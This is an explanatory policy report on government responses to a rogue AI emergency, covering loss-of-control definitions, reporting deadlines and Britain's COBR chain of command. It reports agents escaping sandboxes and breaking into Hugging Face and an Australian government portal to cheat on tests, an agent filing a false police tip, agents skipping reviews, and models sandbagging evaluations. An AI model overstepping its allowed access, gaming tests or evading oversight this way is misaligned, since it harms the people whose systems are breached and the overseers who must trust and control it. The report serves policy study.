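# How governments would respond to a rogue AI: chains of command, scientific advice and decision deadlines

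## What a rogue AI emergency is and how governments manage emergencies

In a rogue AI emergency, an artificial intelligence system acts against the intentions of its developer, its operator and the government, and threatens more harm than the organisation running it can handle alone. The most likely cause is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little human supervision. Governments would have to adapt their routines for floods, epidemics, power cuts and cyberattacks. The hardest case is an ultimatum, in which the AI threatens harm unless a government meets a demand by a deadline. No government has reported receiving one. In 2026, however, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone intending it, and those cases give some evidence of how companies and governments react.

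### Loss of control and rogue AI

Researchers call the general danger "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The newer wording is easier to use in a crisis, since officials can estimate the cost of recovery, whereas a path may be unclear only because nobody has looked for one yet.

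The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models sets a lower threshold than the safety report. It covers any risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes both definitions. An agent that ignores a stop command for an afternoon might count under the Code, but it would count under the safety report's definition only if stopping it proved extremely expensive. A low threshold gives ministers false alarms, while a high one may delay calling an incident a loss of control until the easiest remedies are no longer available.

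Loss of control can happen without a rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones. In an accidental case, many automated systems might compete for energy or money faster than people can intervene, with no single system working against its operator. An AI can also go rogue without any loss of control in the safety report's sense, if the operator notices and switches it off the same day. Everyday usage of "rogue" is looser. The headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) described an episode in July 2026 in which agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company. OpenAI ended the episode within days of its first alert.

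On the first day, a rogue AI emergency can look much like misuse, a state cyberattack or an ordinary software failure. It differs from them because there may be nobody to arrest or deter, and the AI may obstruct the repair. In misuse, a person chooses the harmful goal and uses the AI as a tool, so the police have someone to arrest. In a state cyberattack, the victim can warn, sanction or retaliate against the government responsible. An ordinary software failure has no goal behind it. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024, the repair was laborious, but the update did not obstruct the engineers.

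The line between a rogue AI and human misuse is not always clear. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which would begin as misuse but could end with nobody in control of it. A victim may also see only an intrusion, with no sign of who or what is behind it.

### Phases of an emergency, and its scale

Emergency planners commonly divide their work into anticipation, preparation, response and recovery. Anticipation means working out what could happen and how likely it is. Preparation means putting the necessary plans, legal powers and equipment in place and holding exercises. During the response, officials try to stop the harm and protect people, and in recovery they restore services and learn from what went wrong.

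Anticipating an AI emergency is harder than anticipating a flood, because flood planners have decades of river records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers must make decisions before they have clear evidence about a system's capabilities, but waiting for that evidence could leave society exposed. Pre-release tests are often a poor guide to how a system behaves in use, and in experiments some models have performed worse during evaluations than in other settings.

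Computer security has its own version of the cycle, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out in 2012. It runs from preparation through detection and analysis to containment, eradication and recovery, and ends with a review. Detection is a separate stage because an intrusion, unlike a flood, can go unseen for months. Gruetzemacher builds on this scheme and divides the response into two steps. Containment cuts an AI off from what it needs to run, such as data centres, networks and electricity. "Threat neutralization" then removes the AI itself. Gruetzemacher insists that this happen before anyone lifts the containment, because otherwise the emergency would start again.

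Who handles an event depends on its scale. An incident is a harmful or potentially harmful event that the affected organisation can manage with its normal staff and powers, perhaps with outside help. An emergency threatens serious damage and needs special arrangements. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, that damage may be to human welfare, the environment or national security. In a catastrophe, the damage is so widespread that it also disables the hospitals, networks or officials that would normally respond.

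Researchers have proposed finer scales for AI. The top level in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes large-scale harm, corrective measures that no longer work and few remaining ways to contain the system. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. The mildest is monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems. The next includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. The most severe is switching off critical infrastructure, such as the power supply, and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. This is one researcher's proposal and not any government's doctrine, but it shows that a government's most severe response could turn an emergency into a catastrophe.

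### The cases of 2026

In the best-documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test computers and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test. The two companies noticed the activity independently. Hugging Face's security team stopped it on the company's own machines after about two and a half days, and had already begun containment when OpenAI got in touch.

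OpenAI was slower. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what those signs meant. The decisive alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face and nearly eight weeks after the early signs. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI could tell it whose agents were responsible. The agents had reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, meaning the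 file of numbers that makes up the trained model.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three intrusions into real organisations. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful code ran on 15 outside computers and a security firm lost credentials.

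The Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest of the three carried on. In July Anthropic said the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their fit with what people intend. It later signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation that would initially last eight weeks and use test transcripts and staff interviews. Investigators with that much access may need weeks to tell a mistake from a rogue system, so a minister on the first day will probably have to act without knowing which it is.

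The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tests advanced models and advises ministers on their risks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

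In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get the data it sought and broke into a government statistics portal. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at first said the breach happened on 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Documents later tabled in parliament dated it to 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

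No Australian system alerted the government to the breach. OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, which was 92 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for the first 53 of those days and knew for the next 30 without telling Australia. KBIA reported that officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

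The hack did little harm. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal files but no personal information, and the government closed the portal. Albanese called the hack minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though he had earlier called the situation unacceptable. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* (2026) for a review of the government's arrangements still use the least serious official label, "cyber incident". LBC's *OpenAI agent hacked into Australian website in first known breach* reported that this might be the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website.

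These cases resemble the feared emergency in several ways. The agents entered systems that nobody had meant them to enter, and some kept going after meeting a refusal or recognising that the target was real. In most cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the developer, weeks or months afterwards. But the cases lack the features that would make ministers' decisions hardest. No agent made a demand of a government, though one OpenAI agent set another agent a six-minute deadline. None made a durable escape, which would mean continuing to run where its developer could not reach it. Anthropic states that Claude never copied itself out of the test environment. None of the cases was a loss of control by the safety report's definition, because the developers could end the runs with modest effort.

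That record is less reassuring than it seems, because Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure of one prompted it to look. The number of known intrusions therefore depends on how hard companies have searched as well as how often agents misbehave, and an agent that hid its activity well would be the least likely to be counted.

### Why a rogue AI is unlike a flood or a pandemic

Officials usually have some warning of a river flood, and a new virus takes days or weeks to spread from country to country, so they have time to meet, read the forecasts and meet again. AI agents may move faster. In its reconstruction of the July campaign, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in some four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. A crisis committee such as Britain's COBR, meeting every twelve hours, would have had nearly 2,000 new actions to catch up on each time. Attackers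 in general are also getting faster. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, HeadTopics reported.

The whole emergency need not be fast, however. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. The OpenAI episode fits that view, since there were weeks of small signs that the right people did not see or understand before a few days of rapid intrusion. Speed would hurt a government most if it had wasted the slower early period. Defenders can also use fast machines, and Hugging Face relied partly on its own AI agents to detect and stop the intruders.

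An AI can also run in many places at once, because anyone who has the model weights can copy and run it. Unlike viruses, the copies can share what they learn. OpenAI's agents did something close to this when they shared discoveries and divided up work, although their tests were supposed to keep most of them apart. Stopping the runs worked because all the agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. If copies were running elsewhere, switching off one data centre would not stop them, and officials would have to prove that no copy remained. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when the restrictions ease.

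The most important difference from a natural disaster is that a rogue AI may respond to what the government does. A flood does not react to an evacuation order, and a virus evolves under pressure from vaccines but cannot anticipate the vaccination plan. A capable AI might read published plans, follow the news and infer the next countermeasure from the first, which makes the problem more like a siege or a hostage-taking. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a planned series of escalating steps against an adversary that adapts, with people authorising each one. For accidental loss of control, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, because breaking the connection ends the problem.

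There is little evidence for this last feature. When OpenAI rebuilt a compromised internal system on 8 July and resumed its tests, agents regained unauthorised internet access the same day by another route. They were getting round a technical obstacle to finish a task, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they were trying to outwit the security team. Australian officials had taken no countermeasures for an agent to react to, because they learned of the break-in twelve weeks after it happened.

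## Detecting the incident and declaring an emergency

Before a government can respond to a rogue AI, the developer or a victim has to notice something wrong and report it to a regulator or a security agency. Officials there check whether the report is genuine and work out who or what is behind the activity. Somebody with enough authority then decides whether the event is an emergency.

### Noticing that something is wrong

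*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines how governments and companies would detect, escalate and contain a loss of control. It finds that detection relies on tests before a model's release and on the developer's own monitoring afterwards, with few independent checks on either. Incidents involving open-source models are even harder to detect, because people can modify and run these models where no developer is monitoring them. Governments and companies also have not agreed which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or which warning signs matter most.

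Even a leading developer can miss a great deal of activity on its own machines. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed, and that some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

Businesses that only use agents may see less. The technology company HelmGuard began monitoring its own agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in outside software that nobody had approved. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but HelmGuard's defences stopped it. All this happened 50 to 100 steps into a task, where someone checking only the finished work would not look. HelmGuard's chief technology officer, Miller, gave this account in *Cyber security*, an opinion column. Miller works in AI security and so has a professional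 stake in the subject, but the behaviour resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own records.

Data centre operators could provide a separate check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies supplying computing power work with the authorities to watch for signs of an AI copying itself. Somani and colleagues likewise want governments to share more information and track computing resources. Such monitoring might catch an AI that had spread to rented machines, but it would be much less useful against agents that stay on their developer's computers and attack from there, as OpenAI's did.

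The remaining source of warning is the developer's staff. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels for them and protect whistleblowers. The OpenAI team that saw the early signs in May would have had something to disclose, but it is less clear that anyone on the team thought the signs serious enough to report to a government.

### Deadlines for reporting

Legislators have focused on incident reporting because a law can set a deadline for it. Zhang and colleagues describe the American and European rules. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives the deadlines in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the country's 2018 cybersecurity regulations.

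| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Large AI developers | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large AI developers | Safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models | Developers of models with "systemic risk" that follow the Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties |
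| EU Code of Practice | As above | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, and certain digital and IT providers | Significant incident affecting the security of systems, even without disruption | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full report | Not yet law |

The British deadline would run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so even a short deadline would not speed up detection. OpenAI took 53 days to discover its agent's break-in at Services Australia and another 30 to tell the agency. If a 24-hour rule like the British one had applied to OpenAI, the news would have come on about day 54 instead of day 83, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 53 days.

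California's 24-hour reporting deadline applies only when injury is imminent. It would probably not have applied to the 2026 intrusions described so far, since none appears to have put anyone in immediate physical danger. A rogue AI could likewise spend its first days collecting passwords and computing power without hurting anyone. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and a report required only when injury is imminent could come after that point.

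The European Code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July campaign covered about four and a half days, so a developer could comply with the Code and still report an attack of that kind after it had ended. The Code also says that reporting a serious incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. This is sensible in a crisis, because companies that fear liability have a reason to spend the first hours with their lawyers.

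While the American and European rules bind the companies that develop AI, Britain's Bill mainly binds organisations that an AI might attack or run on. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026), these include operators of essential services in healthcare, energy, drinking water and transport, along with cloud providers, online marketplaces and search engines. The Bill would add some medium and large companies that manage other firms' IT, as well as data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if the centre serves only its owner. An AI developer with no such business in Britain would seem to have no duty to report under these provisions unless a regulator designated it a critical supplier.

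A developer knows which agents it was running and what instructions they had, but may not know what damage they did. The victim can see the damage but may not know which agents caused it or what they had been told to do. A government that hears from only one of them will be missing important facts, and no rule in the table currently guarantees that it will hear from both.

Reports also have to reach people who can use them. Under the British Bill, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, would receive each notification alongside the relevant regulator. This should partly address a complaint from Lord Birt, a member of the House of Lords, that too many regulators share the work. According to Mondaq, Birt objected that the Bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors and proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, but the government rejected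 the idea of a single regulator. Zhang and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI regulation, and the two state laws are designed to alert state authorities. The president's advisers might first hear of an incident from a governor's office or from the company.

### Britain's clause on AI agents

The British government added AI agents to the Bill late in its passage. It tabled an amendment on 19 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, and the House of Lords agreed to the new clause on 26 October. Miller writes that many people see the Hugging Face intrusion as the reason.

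The clause would let the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, so that ministers can learn how such incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Because this is a power to investigate, it would help officials on the first day only if somebody had already told them about the incident. Ministers will set much of the detail later in secondary legislation, the rules they make under an Act of Parliament, and the government has promised to consult industry on it. Some MPs wanted the Bill to also include a power to shut down data centres, as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported.

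Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers power over AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their systems. On that reading, the government could question an American developer whose agent had broken into a British hospital, which the Bill's ordinary reporting duties would probably not allow. But ministers may be reluctant to use such a power. When the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was asked in early December about forcing AI developers to accept independent testing, he warned that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it took such a legal step (Nation.Cymru, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has instead said he will use Britain's presidency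 of the G20 to seek international agreement that developers report incidents quickly.

The wording is also hard to apply. During the Commons debate on 24 November, the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture. According to Miller, the minister said he might have to write to her. An official deciding at night whether to wake a minister would need such an example.

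In the Australian break-in, OpenAI could have switched the agent off at any time, so in a strict sense it had not lost control. But it went weeks without noticing what the agent had done, which sounds like a loss of oversight. Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, and most businesses do not monitor their agents closely. If the regulations adopt the narrow reading, the least careful companies could fall outside the clause. The secondary legislation could settle this by defining oversight as something a company ought to have.

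The Bill also leaves a gap for near misses. Miller writes that because HelmGuard's agent caused no incident when it tried to get the company's secrets, HelmGuard could report the attempt voluntarily or not at all. Ben Spencer, the opposition's technology spokesman, had tried to close part of this gap in committee in February. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records an amendment under which incident reports would have to state whether an autonomous or adaptive system had failed in a way new to the sector, even if someone had prevented the damage. Officials who want early warning of a rogue AI need to know about failed attempts, but a duty to report every odd action by every agent would produce more reports than they could review.

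By early December 2026 the Bill had not become law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. The clause would take practical effect later still, because secondary legislation has to follow.

### Telling a rogue AI from a criminal, a state or a hoax

Even after a prompt report, officials have to establish who or what is responsible. A criminal gang, a hostile state and a rogue AI might all enter through the same software flaw and steal the same passwords. Whom officials should call first depends on which of these it is, because the most useful help against a rogue AI is likely to come from the company that built it.

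Speed used to be a reasonable clue that a rogue AI was behind an attack, but criminals now use AI too. The NCSC has reported a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) explains that this software lets an AI model operate conventional hacking tools, plan each step and adapt when one fails. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Because so many people now use AI this way, officials who see a relentless automated attack should probably suspect a person first. That is a sound starting assumption, but it would delay them in recognising an attack by a rogue AI.

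A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, shows how long attribution can take. The department detected the incident on the night of Thursday 26 November, according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). On Friday it announced that it had taken services offline as a precaution, and ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* quotes a statement that mentioned only "a cyber incident". The prime minister's office said the same day that it had no evidence of a malicious actor targeting other departments. On Saturday the DWP confirmed that the attack was deliberate. On Monday 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled it.

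Officials took less than two days to confirm publicly that the disruption was not an accident, and about four days to say that AI had played a part. A week after the attack, some services were still offline. The government had not named a culprit or identified the AI tools, and IBTimes UK cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. Ministers may know more than they have said. Even so, the attack was on the government's own computers, and the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre helped from the start.

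The term "AI-enabled" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that people used AI as a tool, which would make the attack a case of misuse. But Burnham used it to support a warning that humans must always keep control of AI systems, so a listener could easily conclude that an AI had acted alone. Nothing the government has published supports that conclusion. In a real loss of control, the term could instead lead investigators to look for a criminal when no person was behind the attack.

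The DWP protected itself without waiting to learn who was responsible. Trevor Dearing, of the security company Illumio, told ITPro that when defenders cannot tell how far an intruder has moved, "the only safe option is to pull the plug". Benefit payments continued, and the department could restore its services once it judged them safe. Officials can take reversible steps like this on their own systems whoever the attacker is. They would need much better evidence before acting against somebody else's data centre or accusing another country.

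The developer may have the best evidence. In July, OpenAI rather than Hugging Face identified the agents responsible, and Anthropic's search of its own records produced results within about a day. A government facing an unexplained attack would therefore do well to ask the few companies with the most capable models to search their logs immediately. This would not work if the attacker were running a downloaded open-source model, and finding nothing would prove little if the agent had concealed its activity.

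Officials must also allow for hoaxes. Anyone can write a message claiming to be an escaped AI, or forge an incident report from a real company. Genuine warnings can also look suspicious, since they often ask the recipient to change passwords or check account activity. In a survey of 1,000 UK adults in May and June 2026 for Exclaimer, which sells email services, 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Business Quarter reports that Exclaimer advises organisations to agree on trusted channels in advance and give recipients an independent way to check a warning. The advice suits governments too, given how long OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread.

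An AI can put false information into an official channel. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so the tip did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident. The police called the delay unacceptable, *Fortune* reported in October. A filter that discards strange messages about AI could also discard a true one, which is a good reason to give developers a direct line to a duty officer.

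### When an incident becomes an emergency

Somani and colleagues at RAND found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and AI companies' published safety frameworks take different approaches to escalation. The researchers recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. Because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain a capable AI, they want developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and governments to help secure model weights.

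China has put more of this into official documents. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out measures for each phase of an emergency, including monitoring and early warning. Zhang and colleagues observe that Chinese AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and less with catastrophes.

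Their remedy is a second set of tiers, based on what a model can do. Each developer would define thresholds of dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks or evading control, test its models against them regularly and commit in advance to stronger safeguards at each threshold. For a model of moderate risk, the company might filter inputs and outputs or restrict access. It might not release a more dangerous model to the public at all. In an emergency, the company would suspend access to the model for both staff and the public, and report to the regulator. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed something similar in July 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that could halt a model's development or release.

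If thresholds are fixed early, nobody has to argue about them during the crisis. But the scheme depends on companies keeping their commitments. Twenty companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight did not. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to write the requirements into law. Their scheme also covers only dangers that tests can measure, and RAND's researchers doubt that models behave the same way in tests as in use.

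Crossing a capability threshold indicates what a model could do, but it does not mean that the model has escaped. Damage is a poor trigger too, because a government that waited for it would declare the emergency too late to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reserve "catastrophe" for events on the scale of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. A usable trigger would have to rest on facts that officials can establish within hours. Two good candidates are whether the developer can no longer stop every running copy, and whether the model's weights have left the developer's control. On the evidence so far, none of the 2026 intrusions would have met either test. Officials would still have to consider the harm a false alarm could do when they set the trigger.

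Governments can also act without waiting for a catastrophe or declaring an emergency. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Central regulators moved to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security.

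## Who is in charge: the chain of command

Once British officials believe that a report of a rogue AI is genuine, the prime minister's office decides whether to convene COBR, the government's crisis meeting of ministers and officials, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. COBR coordinates the response, but the legal powers to give companies orders belong to individual ministers. The government has not said publicly which department would lead on a rogue AI, and a reorganisation in July 2026 made it harder to guess.

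The UK government's *The Amber Book* (2025) sets out how central government manages crises of every kind. Councils, the emergency services and other local bodies handle most emergencies without help from ministers. If an emergency is too big for them, a lead department, the ministry responsible for planning for and managing that kind of emergency, takes over the coordination. COBR is for crises that have national effects across several sectors or that exceed what one department can manage. The manual's guiding thresholds for using COBR also include rare or unique events that differ greatly from what officials had planned for, so a rogue AI could qualify before doing much damage.

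### From the first report to a COBR meeting

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and runs COBR, can learn of an incident from another department, a public agency, local responders or the news. Its National Security Watchkeepers monitor public sources around the clock. Some risks also have response plans with agreed thresholds that trigger a notification when crossed. A warning from an AI developer would probably reach the Cabinet Office through another body, such as the NCSC. It should arrive more directly if the developer calls the AI Security Institute, which has been part of the Cabinet Office since the July reorganisation.

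Cabinet Office officials then assess how serious the harm is, how many sectors it affects, whether the lead department can cope, and how much interest Parliament and the press are taking. The prime minister's office decides whether to activate COBR, on advice from these officials and the lead department. There is no presumption in favour of using COBR, but the Amber Book advises officials who are in doubt to activate it and stand it down later if necessary. That is good advice for a suspected rogue AI, because holding a meeting does not commit ministers to a shutdown, and a false alarm would mainly take up some of senior people's time.

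Experts may have little time to brief ministers during a crisis. *COBR (COBRA)*, a guide from the Institute for Government think tank, records complaints from people who served in past crises. Andy Hayman, a former assistant commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, warned that too many meetings would leave operational staff "running around servicing meetings". Very few people might understand a rogue AI, and ministers would want briefings from the same people who were trying to stop it.

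The prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the secretary of state from the lead department usually chairs COBR. Senior officials normally meet first to work out what ministers need to decide. COBR has no fixed membership, so the chair can invite whoever is useful, including the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who presents the advice of SAGE, the scientific advisory group. One senior official, the Crisis Senior Responsible Owner, advises the lead minister and coordinates the work between meetings. If nobody is an obvious choice for that role, the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, fills it until appointing someone else. The response to a rogue AI would probably start that way, since no official has handled one before.

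COBR's secretariat compiles a single summary of the facts, the Commonly Recognised Information Picture, and shows it on screens in the room. The National Situation Centre collects the data from departments and supplies it. In the manual's sample timetable for the second day of a crisis, departments send their first information after one hour, officials meet after three and ministers meet after seven. COBR can run around the clock at the start of a crisis.

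The summary's accuracy depends on the computers that supply its information. An AI that had entered a department's network might block or alter its reports, and ministers could then all be relying on the same false information. The secretariat has a duty to challenge reports that do not match expectations. In a rogue AI emergency, it would also need a way to check them without the network, such as telephoning an engineer at a power station.

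The secretariat often displays actions on a screen as ministers agree on them, and sends them out very soon after the meeting. Each department involved runs an operations centre that receives the department's actions, passes them on and reports back. The secretariat also takes formal minutes for the historical record but does not circulate them to attendees, so an official who doubts an instruction has to check it with the secretariat or with someone who was in the room.

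### COBR coordinates, but ministers hold the powers

Ministers meeting in COBR act as a cabinet committee, and their decisions bind every member of the government. This obligation is political and gives the committee no legal authority over anyone outside government. Parliament usually gives powers to a secretary of state or a regulator, who must check that the legal conditions are met before using them. If the chair of COBR decides that a data centre should be shut down, the company running it has no legal duty to comply until the right person issues a lawful order. For AI, it is not obvious who that person is or whether existing powers go far enough.

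Under the manual's rules on military help, a department that asks for troops during a COBR meeting doesn't need to send a separate ministerial request if a defence minister is there to accept. The lead department must still agree to meet the costs and put the request in writing. A shutdown order could go out just as quickly if the minister with the power to issue it were in the room with a lawyer and somebody who could reach the data centre's operator. If that minister were missing, COBR could reach a firm decision and still have to wait for someone to carry it out.

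Two features of the system reduce this risk. A minister who cannot attend may, with the chair's consent, send a junior minister with authority to make binding decisions for the department. Civil servants can also use many of a minister's powers on the minister's behalf, under what lawyers call the Carltona principle, after a 1943 court case. An official on night duty might therefore be able to issue an order lawfully, although few would want to order a large company's computers switched off without speaking to the minister first.

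After the attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001, the government used COBR to close British airspace immediately, according to the Institute for Government. This was easy in one respect, because air traffic controllers already directed the aircraft and pilots were used to obeying them, but no similar body directs the computers on which AI runs.

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own crisis structures alongside COBR and lead on the matters that Parliament has devolved to them, while UK ministers keep responsibility for national security. A rogue AI could easily affect both. The UK government's list of lead departments, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), gives the Scottish Government the lead on disruption to hospitals in Scotland and the Northern Ireland Executive the lead on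 disruption to Northern Ireland's electricity. If an AI attacked a hospital in Glasgow and the grid in Belfast, those two governments and the UK government would each lead part of the response.

The Cabinet Office would normally invite the devolved governments to COBR and share information with them. UK ministers must consult them before making emergency regulations that apply in their territory, unless there is no time. This arrangement keeps local knowledge in the response, but it means an urgent order has to pass through more people.

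### Which department would lead on a rogue AI

The list of lead departments covers 46 types of emergency, from drought to the disruption of broadcasting, but has no entry for AI. It dates from August 2023 and still assigns telecommunications and space services to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which no longer exists. The government left a small number of risks off the list for national security reasons, so it may have assigned rogue AI to somebody in secret. That would help the officials who know about it, but a power company or an AI developer still wouldn't know whom to call.

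The gap arises from how the government classifies AI. In a written answer to Parliament in February 2026, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, said the government treated AI as a "chronic risk" (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The label is for problems that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life over years. The government deliberately gives these problems no lead department because they cut across departments. This makes sense for AI's effect on jobs or public trust, but it is a poor fit for an agent that breaks into a water company overnight.

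Jarvis added that DSIT kept its own register of AI risks, which included loss-of-control scenarios. When another member of Parliament asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, pointed to research by the AI Security Institute (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). So until the summer, DSIT was at least the natural place to start.

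Andy Burnham abolished DSIT within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out where its work went. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute. The culture department took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service. The business department took science and innovation. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that it also took AI regulation. Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) described this as scattering responsibility for technology across government.

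In an emergency, the lead department might be the one responsible for whatever the AI damaged. The energy department would lead if the AI cut off electricity in Great Britain, the Treasury if it disrupted banks, and the health department if it disrupted hospitals in England. The culture department would presumably lead if it disrupted telephone networks, because that department inherited responsibility for telecoms. This approach doesn't settle who leads when one AI attacks several sectors at once, or when it has escaped but not yet damaged anything. The lead department is meant to deal with the cause of a crisis as well as its main effect, but the energy department, for example, has no special knowledge of how to stop an AI.

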